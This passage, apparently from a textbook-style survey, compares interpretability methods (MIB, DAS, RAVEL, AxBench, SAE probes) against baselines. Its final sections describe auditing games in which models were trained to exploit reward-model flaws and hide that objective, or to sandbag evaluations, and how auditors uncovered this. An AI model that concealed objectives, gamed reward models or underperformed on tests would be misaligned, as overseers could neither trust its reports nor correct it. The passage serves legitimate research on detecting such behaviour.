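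The floor depends on how the pairs of addition problems are chosen. Half of MIB's pairs are random, and in about half of those, both sums have the same carried digit, so swapping it shouldn't change the answer. The non-random pairs always require a change, so a swap with no effect would score about 25% overall. Mueller and colleagues give the example of 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, where swapping the carried digit should change 92 to 82. But 82 is also the correct answer to 11 + 71, so a swap that copied the whole answer would pass too. If the rest of the non-random pairs are similar, copying whole answers would score about 50% overall without isolating the carried digit.

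### How the methods choose features

The crudest method in MIB copies the full vector, which moves everything the activation holds. Three others divide the activation into units and swap only some of them. One uses the standard dimensions (the individual numbers in the activation), another uses principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and the third uses SAE latents. All three select units with a learned mask, trained so that swapping those units produces the answers the algorithm predicts.

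*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced, also learns the directions themselves, like the training procedure that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca. The researcher decides how many directions to use, and training starts from random ones at right angles to each other. After each swap, it compares the model's output with the algorithm's answer and adjusts the directions to reduce the error. If *h* is the original activation, *s* the saved one and *R* a matrix whose rows are the learned directions, each of length 1, the swap is

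h′ = h + RᵀR(s − h)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, where *h* is (3, 1), *s* is (1, 5) and the single learned direction is (0.6, 0.8). The component along that direction is 2.6 for *h* and 4.6 for *s*. The swap moves *h* along the direction by the difference, 2, which gives (4.2, 2.6). The new activation matches *s* along the learned direction and *h* at right angles to it, though neither of its numbers is copied from *h* or *s*. Earlier versions of the test, by contrast, assumed that each variable had its own neurons.

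All the methods except the full vector learn from the hypothesized algorithm, but only DAS uses it to construct features. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected DAS to do best and treat its score as a target for methods that find features without using the algorithm.

### MIB's results

For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesized algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. MIB tests both variables, the position and the letter. Suppose the right answer is the third option in a question with options labeled A to D, and the first option in another question with options labeled W to Z. Copying the position from the second question to the first should make the model answer A, while copying the letter should make it answer W.

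Mueller and colleagues repeated the search at every layer. They reported the average across layers and the best single layer, using whichever of two token positions scored higher at each layer. These are the percentages for Gemma-2:

| Method | Answer letter: average | Answer letter: best | Position: average | Position: best | Carried digit: average | Carried digit: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
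| DAS | 95 | 97 | 77 | 93 | 31 | 35 |
| Masked standard dimensions | 84 | 99 | 63 | 84 | 33 | 43 |
| Masked SAE latents | 73 | 90 | 51 | 65 | 32 | 44 |
| Masked principal components | 57 | 96 | 52 | 81 | 32 | 44 |
| Full vector | 61 | 100 | 44 | 77 | 29 | 35 |

A method's score at its best layer shows whether it can isolate the variable anywhere in the model, but a high score there can be misleadingly easy to get. Copying the full vector scores 100% for the answer letter at one layer, more than DAS scores at its best layer, probably because the activation there holds little that matters except the answer. The average score across layers shows whether a method can separate the variable from other information at many depths. But even a perfect method could have a low average, since a model may compute a variable only in its middle layers and stop using it later.

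SAE features did worse than the model's own dimensions on both multiple-choice variables. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features generally aren't better units than those dimensions for locating known variables. They suspect that principal components did poorly on the multiple-choice questions because they were computed from only about 100 examples.

Small differences in the table mean little, partly because scores changed between versions of the paper. In Mueller and colleagues' preprint, the average for the answer letter was 89 with masked standard dimensions and 76 with SAE latents, and both averages were lower in the later version. The best-layer score for principal components rose from 79 to 96. The multiple-choice test set is also small, and taking the highest score from many layers favors lucky results.

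The Mary-and-John task needs a different score because its algorithm predicts the size of the logit difference instead of a single answer. The two variables are the repeated name and its position. MIB measures the squared error of the prediction, so lower is better. DAS scored 2.08 for the name and 2.20 for the position, compared with 2.82 and 2.45 for the best assignment of whole attention heads. That assignment matched the position to three of the four heads that steer attention away from "John", and the name to the fourth. Since these scores have no fixed upper limit, they can't be averaged with the percentages from other tasks.

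### RAVEL and the separation of facts

A model that can name Paris's continent, country and language must represent all three facts, possibly in the same neurons. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one such fact without changing the others. For example, the experimenter runs a model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the supposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia", but with the same replacement it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

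The test has two scores. *Cause* is the share of swaps that change the targeted fact to the other city's value. *Isolation* is the share that leave a different fact unchanged, averaged over all the other facts. The overall score is

disentanglement = ½ (cause + isolation)

A swap that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, and a swap that turns Paris completely into Tokyo has the reverse. Both get a disentanglement score of 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only a fifth of the way from these useless swaps to perfect separation.

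RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It has 3,552 cities with six attributes each, including time zone and latitude. One version of the test uses cities not seen in training, and another uses new prompts about familiar cities, so a method can't succeed just by memorizing its training examples. Huang and colleagues got the best results in Llama2-7B by training DAS to change one fact while preserving the others.

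A perfect score may be impossible. A city's country determines its continent, so a model might derive "Europe" from "France" and store no separate continent feature. Changing the country to Japan would then change the continent too, however good the method was. Huang and colleagues say that such a failure helps show how the model organizes information.

MIB uses the continent, country and language of cities, with equal numbers of swaps that should and shouldn't change the answer, so doing nothing scores 50%. On Gemma-2, DAS averaged 75% for continent, 62% for language and 57% for country. Swapping the full vector averaged between 45% and 49%. DAS clearly isolates the continent to some extent, but its average for country is only slightly better than doing nothing, although its best layer for country reached 67%.

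### What a low score means

Every method averaged between 29% and 33% for the carried digit in Gemma-2, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. Results were somewhat better in Llama-3.1, where DAS averaged 54% and reached 65% at the best layer. They see only faint signs of success there, which seems right because copying whole answers could score about 50%.

One explanation is that the algorithm is wrong and these models add without using a carried digit. In 2025, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", and Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued that they use trigonometry. Mueller and colleagues think Gemma-2 probably did worse than Llama-3.1 because it splits numbers into single digits.

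Another explanation is that the variable exists but the methods can't isolate it. Except for SAEs, whose latents involve a nonlinear step, all the methods in the table look for it in fixed directions. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the carried digit might have a nonlinear form, such as the "onion" representations that Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. The search could also have missed the variable because it covered only two tokens and changed one layer at a time.

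The score alone can't separate these explanations. Researchers could test rival algorithms on the same model, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca. They could also run each method on a network built to use a carried digit. If DAS found the digit there but not in Gemma-2, the hypothesis about Gemma-2 would look weaker.

A high score isn't conclusive either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* points out that exact agreement between a model and an algorithm under matching interventions doesn't necessarily show where the model represents each variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues in which several different algorithms fit the same network.

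### Gains from non-linear featurizers

The 2025 BlackboxNLP competition attracted one team to this track. According to Arad and colleagues, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues entered two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network during training, so that it can learn combinations that no single direction captures. The simpler one applies only a function that squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. These are the RAVEL percentages for Llama-3.1:

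| Method | Continent: average | Continent: best | Country: average | Country: best | Language: average | Language: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 53 | 62 | 47 | 53 | 47 | 57 |
| DAS | 75 | 83 | 58 | 64 | 63 | 70 |
| DAS with a small network | 83 | 89 | 70 | 78 | 72 | 79 |
| DAS with squeezing only | 84 | 89 | 70 | 79 | 72 | 79 |

The gains of 8 to 12 points in the averages are substantial, especially for country, where DAS was only 8 points above the floor. They are larger than the 3 to 6 points by which DAS's averages on these facts changed between versions of the MIB paper. Gains on multiple-choice questions were at most 4 points. For the carried digit, the simpler method averaged 53%, compared with 54% for DAS, and the team didn't submit the other method. The team submitted nothing for Gemma-2.

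### Can a flexible map find any algorithm?

Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear featurizer may be able to find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues give this worry a mathematical form. They prove that if the conversion to new coordinates can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

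- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

Roughly, the conversion can identify the input from the activation, compute the variable itself and write it into a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse conversion can pick an activation that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The score is then perfect, even though the conversion has performed the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

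The theorem shows that such a conversion exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to do the conversion for the Mary-and-John task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesized variable was the order in which the names appeared. The conversions reached 100% accuracy at every model size, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task at all. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes a network that can do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, a conversion with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of a linear conversion followed the model's performance on the task much more closely.

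They got similar results with a small network that compares two pairs of inputs and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. With linear conversions, accuracy for the two plausible algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, so the variables seemed easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear conversions, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. But accuracy for a third algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed around 50% with every conversion they tried. They attribute this to a conversion network that was too small. Even when a conversion exists in theory, it can be hard to train.

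### Restrictions on the map

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear conversions, as standard DAS does. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when researchers have reason to believe that the model stores the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in August 2025 that nobody knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If they are right, researchers who allow only linear conversions would miss real variables.

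*Parasite Features* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, even linear conversions can connect causally unrelated features and so imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one of its tests, a linear conversion more flexible than the rotation used in DAS could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations alone failed to recover meaningful representations on harder tasks, so the paper recommends trying more flexible conversions when simple ones fail and checking carefully for spurious pathways.

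Another approach is to weigh accuracy against complexity, so that a complicated conversion must be more accurate than a simple one to get the same score. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a property that the model itself doesn't use. They tried control tasks that measure how much a probe can memorize, and scores that penalize a probe's complexity, but never agreed on how much extra accuracy should offset added complexity. Sutter and colleagues don't have an answer for conversions either.

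Testing on new material is more practical. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear conversions worked on new sentences with names from the training data, but failed when the test used different names. This suggests that the conversions had memorized something about the names. RAVEL applies the same idea by testing on unseen cities.

By these standards, the competition's RAVEL gains are promising but unproven. The method with an extra network did no better than the simpler one, so the gains don't seem to come from flexibility alone. It also failed to improve the carried-digit score, which suggests that it can't create whatever variable researchers look for. Since the extra network operates only during training, the final swap may be less flexible than the conversions that Sutter and colleagues tested. Arad and colleagues still want more controls before anyone concludes that these methods isolate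 concepts the model really uses.

A control that takes little compute would be to repeat the training on a copy of Llama-3.1 with random weights and report both scores. The flexible conversions scored 100% on the Pythia models with random weights, so a high score on the trained versions added no evidence that those models had learned the algorithm.

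## Comparing interpretability methods with simple baselines

A method can pass a control with random weights and still be unnecessary, because something simpler may do the same job. To find out, researchers compare it with a *baseline*, the simplest adequate alternative, on the same task and with the same data and budget:

gain = method's score − baseline's score

The baselines in MIB, such as swapping a full activation, help judge how well a method locates part of a model. The comparisons in this section use tasks that one can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as making a model write about a bridge or catching harmful requests, so the baseline may be a prompt, a linear probe or a count of words.

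A method's gain over a baseline depends as much on the baseline as on the method. If a method scores 0.80 and a hastily built baseline scores 0.75, the gain is 0.05. If a day of tuning lifts the baseline to 0.82, the gain becomes −0.02, though the method hasn't changed. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this pattern in tests of SAEs as probes. Promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline, which discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win". Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of tuning the baseline well and the new method badly.

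### Prompting and steering on AxBench

The best-known comparison of this kind is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at ICML. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts are Neuronpedia's labels for SAE latents, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, a method gets up to 144 training examples. Half are responses by GPT-4o-mini that include the concept, and half are ordinary responses from the Gemma model.

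In the detection test, the method has to distinguish new passages that contain the concept from passages that don't. Some of the passages without the concept use a related word in another sense, to make the test harder. The score is the AUROC.

In the steering test, Gemma answers ten everyday instructions while the method tries to work the concept into the answer. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), relevance to the instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

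score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the bridge therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33. An answer that mentions the bridge awkwardly, with ratings of 1, 2 and 2, scores 1.5.

These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
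| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

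SAEs lost on both tests, but for different reasons. Choosing the latent using the training data instead of its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the labels caused most of the shortfall there. The same change didn't help in steering. The detection test is also too easy to separate the leading methods. Counting words worked nearly as well as reading activations, probably because GPT-4o-mini tends to use the same words whenever it writes about a concept.

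Prompting had a large lead in steering Gemma. GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction to include the concept, and Gemma's developers had trained it to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write that this can make the baseline seem unfair. The comparison is unfair as a test of whether a direction represents a concept, but it is useful to anyone choosing a way to control Gemma. The tuning favored the steering vectors, since each could use the best of 14 strengths, picked on half of the instructions, while the prompt got a single attempt. Higher strengths made the answers less relevant.

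### The gap to prompting since launch

Later steering methods have scored much higher, and some have overtaken prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, and Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, list these scores next to their own results:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (January 2025) | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
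| ReFT-r1 (January 2025) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS (2025) | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer (2025) | – | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PrOSV (May 2026) | 0.803 | – | 0.905 |
| A-PSR (May 2026) | – | 0.871 | 1.120 |

On the larger model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.445 below prompting at launch, and A-PSR scored 0.045 above it 16 months later. RePS trains a steering vector on pairs of responses with and without the concept. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce the intervention from a written instruction. PrOSV, by Bao and colleagues, changes activations at only a few tokens of the prompt, and not while the model generates its answer.

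A-PSR, by Heyman and Vandeputte, learns from prompting itself. They compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt, and found that the prompt changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. An ordinary steering vector adds the same amount at every token. Their method calculates the amount from the activation *h*:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

where *z* is the steering direction, α the overall strength, and *w* and *b* are learned. A-PSR does this at every layer, and training makes the resulting activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces.

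Varying the push seems to matter less than the rest of the design. Heyman and Vandeputte's method still scored 1.053 on Gemma-2-9B with the same training and a constant push at every layer, so varying the push added only 0.067. On Gemma-2-2B it added 0.088, and A-PSR beat prompting there, but with a noticeable drop in relevance.

All the prompting scores in the table come from the original AxBench paper. Researchers have spent more than a year improving the steering methods, while the baseline is still one prompt per concept, written by a 2024 model. A day's work on the prompts might erase steering's lead of 0.045. The evidence that steering methods have improved is much stronger than the evidence that they have overtaken prompting.

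Bao and colleagues also tested how well steered models solve grade-school math problems, which an AxBench score does not measure. The prompts in this test are about 1,000 tokens long. Gemma-2-9B solved 93% of the problems without steering, 89% with a steering prompt, and 67% with PrOSV. With a vector trained the same way but applied at every token, it solved 4%. Prompting also included the concept more successfully than PrOSV, with an overall steering score of 1.33 against 0.58.

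Steering vectors did better than prompting when the user's instructions told the model to avoid the concept. Prompting was the weakest method in that test because a model that follows one instruction can also follow the opposite one. Vectors applied at every token resisted these instructions best, but they ruin the model's arithmetic.

A steering method that does worse than prompting can still improve results when the two are combined. On a test of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B followed 86% of them when they were in the prompt and at most 72% with steering alone. It followed 93% with both the prompt and one of Heyman and Vandeputte's single-layer steering methods.

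SAEs have improved on AxBench too, but remain behind prompting. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) argues that the latents in the original comparison were poorly chosen. Many latents respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output, and keeping only those that do affect it nearly tripled the SAE score. In Bao and colleagues' table, the filtered score for Gemma-2-9B is 0.546, up from 0.191. If the filter drops some concepts entirely, the remaining ones may be an easier test.

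Jørgensen and Hansen labeled SAE latents with tags that people had given Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of descriptions written by a language model. With several of their label sets, SAE steering matched AxBench's LoRA score. The results aren't directly comparable, because they used different layers and concepts from AxBench and kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and label. Prompting also did better with their simpler labels. They also found cases where the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to text that fully matched the label.

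The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that its "shift adapter" steers Gemma-2-2B almost as well as LoRA on AxBench. LoRA performed worse than prompting when AxBench launched, so nearly matching LoRA is weak evidence about how the adapter compares with prompting.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

The 113 probing tasks that SAEBench later adopted come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Each task is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. An SAE computes its latents from the model's activation, so they can't give a probe more information than the activation does. But if the latents correspond to concepts, a probe on them might need fewer examples or be less easily misled by bad ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested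 for this advantage in difficult conditions.

Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. To avoid choosing a method after seeing the test results, the researchers selected the one that did best on validation data. They then measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the result on separate test data.

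Adding another probing method to choose from can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while the SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. A researcher who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe and loses 0.01 on the test data. Choosing by test score would hide this loss and make SAEs look useful.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training data to as few as two examples and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score at any setting, although the procedure picked them for up to 40 tasks.

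When the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels, the validation data became unreliable too, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again had no advantage on average. On eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations into another language, logistic regression often generalized better than the SAE probe.

These results cover existing SAEs for two models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and mostly probes on the last token. They don't rule out that better SAEs could succeed. But they are stronger evidence than a failure on one task, because the researchers chose conditions in which they expected SAEs to help.

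### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety-relevant task, training probes on Gemma-2-9B to recognize requests with harmful intent. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to rely on the main concepts involved, such as danger or violence. An ordinary linear probe, which uses the full activation, could pick up accidental patterns in the training data and fail on unfamiliar requests.

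The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some harmful test requests had new jailbreaks attached, texts meant to trick a model into complying. Other requests contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as rewriting it in capital letters.

The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. No single SAE latent matched it, although some came close after the team trained the SAEs further on chat data. Probes with five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe. They were close to perfect on familiar data but did worse on new data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

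The SAEs' one success was revealing a flaw in an early version of the training data. A latent that responded to question marks showed that only the harmless requests included questions. The team corrected the data, which made the comparison harder for the SAEs because the linear probe could no longer make the mistake they were supposed to prevent. Manual inspection might also have caught the problem, and Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary probe.

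It isn't clear why the SAEs did worse. They lose some relevant information, since probes on the SAE's reconstruction of an activation were slightly less accurate than probes on the original. Gemma may also not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the linear probe succeeded by combining many others. The team stopped giving priority to basic SAE research after this result and parallel failures in probing, unlearning and steering.

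Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment wasn't a test of SAEs, because even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's activations into concepts might not produce probes that generalize better. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the latents' labels and decide which ones the probe may use. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's objection is sound for this probing result alone, but less persuasive against the wider pattern of failures, which the team also cited.

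### Known and unknown concepts

Every test so far starts with a concept a person has already named, and most give the baseline labeled examples of it. Linear probes are designed for this setting. An SAE needs no labels, so its main use may be to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised methods on AxBench require concepts to be known in advance.

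Even a poor score for a known concept may be misleading. A reader of Google DeepMind's report suggested that a model might use its own concept of "schmarmful" intent, which overlaps with harmful intent but isn't identical to it. An SAE that found this concept would score lower than a linear probe on human labels, but better predict what the model will do. The reader proposed testing whether SAEs can predict a refusal from part of a prompt.

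Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested discovery more directly. Model diffing is the search for unexpected differences between two models, for example before and after an update. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and compared two ways of analyzing the responses:

- In the baseline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses. Software groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes each group.
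- In the SAE method, a third model with an SAE reads all the responses. The latents whose frequency differs most between the two sets become candidates, and a language model describes them.

Both methods produce claims such as "Model A uses more tables". A judge checked each claim on responses to 500 new prompts and decided whether the behavior was stronger in A, stronger in B or absent. *Frequency* is the share of prompts where the behavior appears, and *accuracy* is the share of those where the claim names the right model. One claim about harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). A single combined score would not distinguish a rare but reliable sign like this from a common but weak one.

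Accuracy and frequency were similar for the two methods in all three experiments. In the first, one model had extra training on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the baseline detected that the model's average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Another experiment compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and both methods detected that the newer one used more tables. The baseline described them as tables, while the SAE method described more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the SAE method explicitly reported more mathematical notation, which a separate count confirmed.

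In the remaining experiment, the altered model assumed its user was female, and neither method detected this. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never appeared explicitly in the responses. They think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have detected it.

The study is a limited test of discovery because the SAE belonged to a third model and processed only text, so it had no better access to the altered model than the baseline had. The results weaken the claim that SAEs are better at finding patterns in text, but not the claim that they can find concepts a model represents but doesn't express in its output. The metrics also cover only the differences that a method reports, so they don't measure how many it missed. Audits that compare white-box and black-box tools on a model with a hidden behavior are a better test of whether a method can find unexpressed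 concepts and how much it misses.

Marks puts only about 35% of interpretability's expected value in discovering unanticipated problems. He expects more from cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. For example, he and his colleagues used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting professions from biographies, without any gender labels. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that this made the task less impressive, but argues that such a shortcut won't exist for every unwanted concept. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, since the effort that goes into interpretability could go into collecting the missing data instead.

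### What a lost comparison can show

An interpretability method's loss to a baseline can be evidence against that method or against the need for interpretability in general, depending on the baseline. Marks argues that if an obvious method unrelated to interpretability wins, the whole field is less useful for that task. Prompting's win on AxBench is an example. If the winner is another interpretability technique, the result is mainly evidence about which technique works better.

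Linear probes are hard to classify as either an interpretability method or a baseline. Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier and ignore the direction it finds. On that view, the harmful-intent result is bad news for the field. But the probe worked because the information was easy to read from Gemma's activations, which is useful to know about the model.

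Beating a baseline doesn't necessarily demonstrate understanding either. A-PSR could have beaten prompting on AxBench without explaining anything, so Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely it imitates a prompt's effect inside a model. In tests of flattery in Llama-3.2-3B, A-PSR produced activations from the tenth layer onwards that were closer to the original prompt's than those produced by a differently worded prompt with the same purpose. This supports the idea that the prompt acts largely along one direction per layer, but the idea fails for several kinds of formatting instruction, which A-PSR couldn't imitate well.

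A steering method can improve while falling further behind prompting. At layer 20, ReFT-r1 scored higher on Gemma-2-9B than on Gemma-2-2B, but its gap to prompting doubled because the larger model is much better at following prompts. A researcher who tracked only the gap, on a larger model each year, could conclude that steering was getting worse when it was improving. The gap may not keep growing with model size, though. On Qwen2.5-32B, PrOSV scored 1.102 and prompting scored 1.060 in tests by Bao and colleagues, who used 100 concepts and ran the prompting baseline themselves.

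A strong baseline can be a useful result in itself. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the linear probe recognized harmful intent, and they expect that developers could use such probes to monitor frontier models for unsafe behavior with little compute.

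## Blind auditing games with human teams

In tests against baselines, the researcher usually knows what to look for, such as harmful requests. Someone who has to judge whether a new model is safe may not know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. A blind auditing game imitates that situation. A red team trains a hidden behavior or objective into a model, and a blue team investigates it without knowing what the red team did. A judge then compares the blue team's conclusions with the known answer. Evan Hubinger proposed such a game in *Automating Auditing*, a research plan he wrote for Redwood Research. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have since run games with human investigators.

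### From a tool to a correct conclusion

An audit succeeds only if a tool brings up something relevant and the investigator notices it and works out what it means. Suppose an SAE brings up a relevant latent in 80% of audits, the investigator notices it in half of those, and interprets it correctly in three-quarters of the cases where they notice it. Audits then succeed 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30% of the time.

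The scores in earlier sections measure parts of this chain. A high explanation score doesn't help an investigator who never finds the right latent among millions of others. An auditing game measures the whole chain, including steps that nobody thought to score. Neel Nanda, commenting on the 2025 Anthropic game, called such games one of the best ways so far to test the usefulness of techniques for understanding models. But the result of a game doesn't show which step caused a loss or which tool led to a win.

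### Planting an objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, describe the best-known game. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judgment and scores each response. The red team wanted Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever earns high scores from reward models, even when those scores are mistaken. It planted this objective, which the researchers call reward-model sycophancy, as follows:

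1. The red team invented 52 flaws in reward models. One was that they give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even for an omelette. It trained Haiku on synthetic documents that described these flaws as real.
2. It trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the flaws.
3. It trained Haiku never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

To verify the objective, the red team tested Haiku on the five remaining flaws and on new ones that the team described only during the test. Haiku exploited these too. The habits have nothing in common except that, according to Haiku's training text, reward models score them highly. The red team could therefore be fairly confident that it had planted a general objective instead of 47 separate habits. The game needed this check to have a reliable correct answer for judging the auditing teams.

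Four teams then investigated the model, three with a sample of its training data and one with no access to the data. After exploring the model freely, each team learned about one of the odd behaviors and had to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behavior to errors in reward models and include the full list of 52.

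All three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The decisive evidence was the small set of documents about reward-model flaws. A team that found them could read the list of flaws or ask the model what it knew about them. Anthropic's summary of the study, also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), reports that the best team found these documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes.

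### What the SAEs added

That researcher succeeded with an SAE, by giving the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searching the active features until one turned out to respond to documents about reward-model flaws. At first, the SAE seemed to have extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Anthropic tested this with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The search found the documents just as well when given the same sentence as its query. The best team could therefore have taken the decisive step without looking inside the model.

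SAEs did better when the researchers started from a symptom. A search for the chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model flaws. The researchers switched these features on and off and established that the features caused the model to add chocolate. This is good evidence that the SAE contained information the search could not find. It is weaker evidence that SAEs help in audits, because the researchers already knew the answer. Anthropic concludes that the work doesn't yet show whether interpretability helps in practice.

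Behavioral tests also gave useful hints. The model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors wrote the beginning of its private reasoning, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. Marks and colleagues also had the model write as someone other than the assistant. One version of this technique revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and another did so in 11.4%.

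Those two techniques almost never revealed the objective in a replication of the experiment, once the model had been trained to resist questioning. For *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents but a different method for the later training. They did find an SAE feature that was active when the model exploited the flaws. This is encouraging for SAEs because theirs wasn't trained on the planted documents, unlike the one in the original game. But they didn't run a game, so they can't tell whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

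### AISI's sandbagging game

Every team in the Anthropic game investigated a model with a hidden objective, so none could raise a false alarm. AISI's game also included harmless models. It concerned sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two scored below their real ability on some tests, and the other three were benign but had odd habits that made them look suspicious.

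One blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, it had to give every sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough. It classified only one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger but missing the other and accusing all three benign models. The team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

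Interpretability had a mixed record in this game. Linear probes gave better evidence than the models' outputs, but they also raised false alarms, and the team found them hard to trust. Training was the most effective way to detect sandbagging, although it also sometimes made benign models appear to be sandbagging. After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs and other techniques, already knowing the answers. Some techniques looked promising, but the researchers didn't find strong evidence that using them would have won the game.

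### A human auditor and an AI agent in 2026

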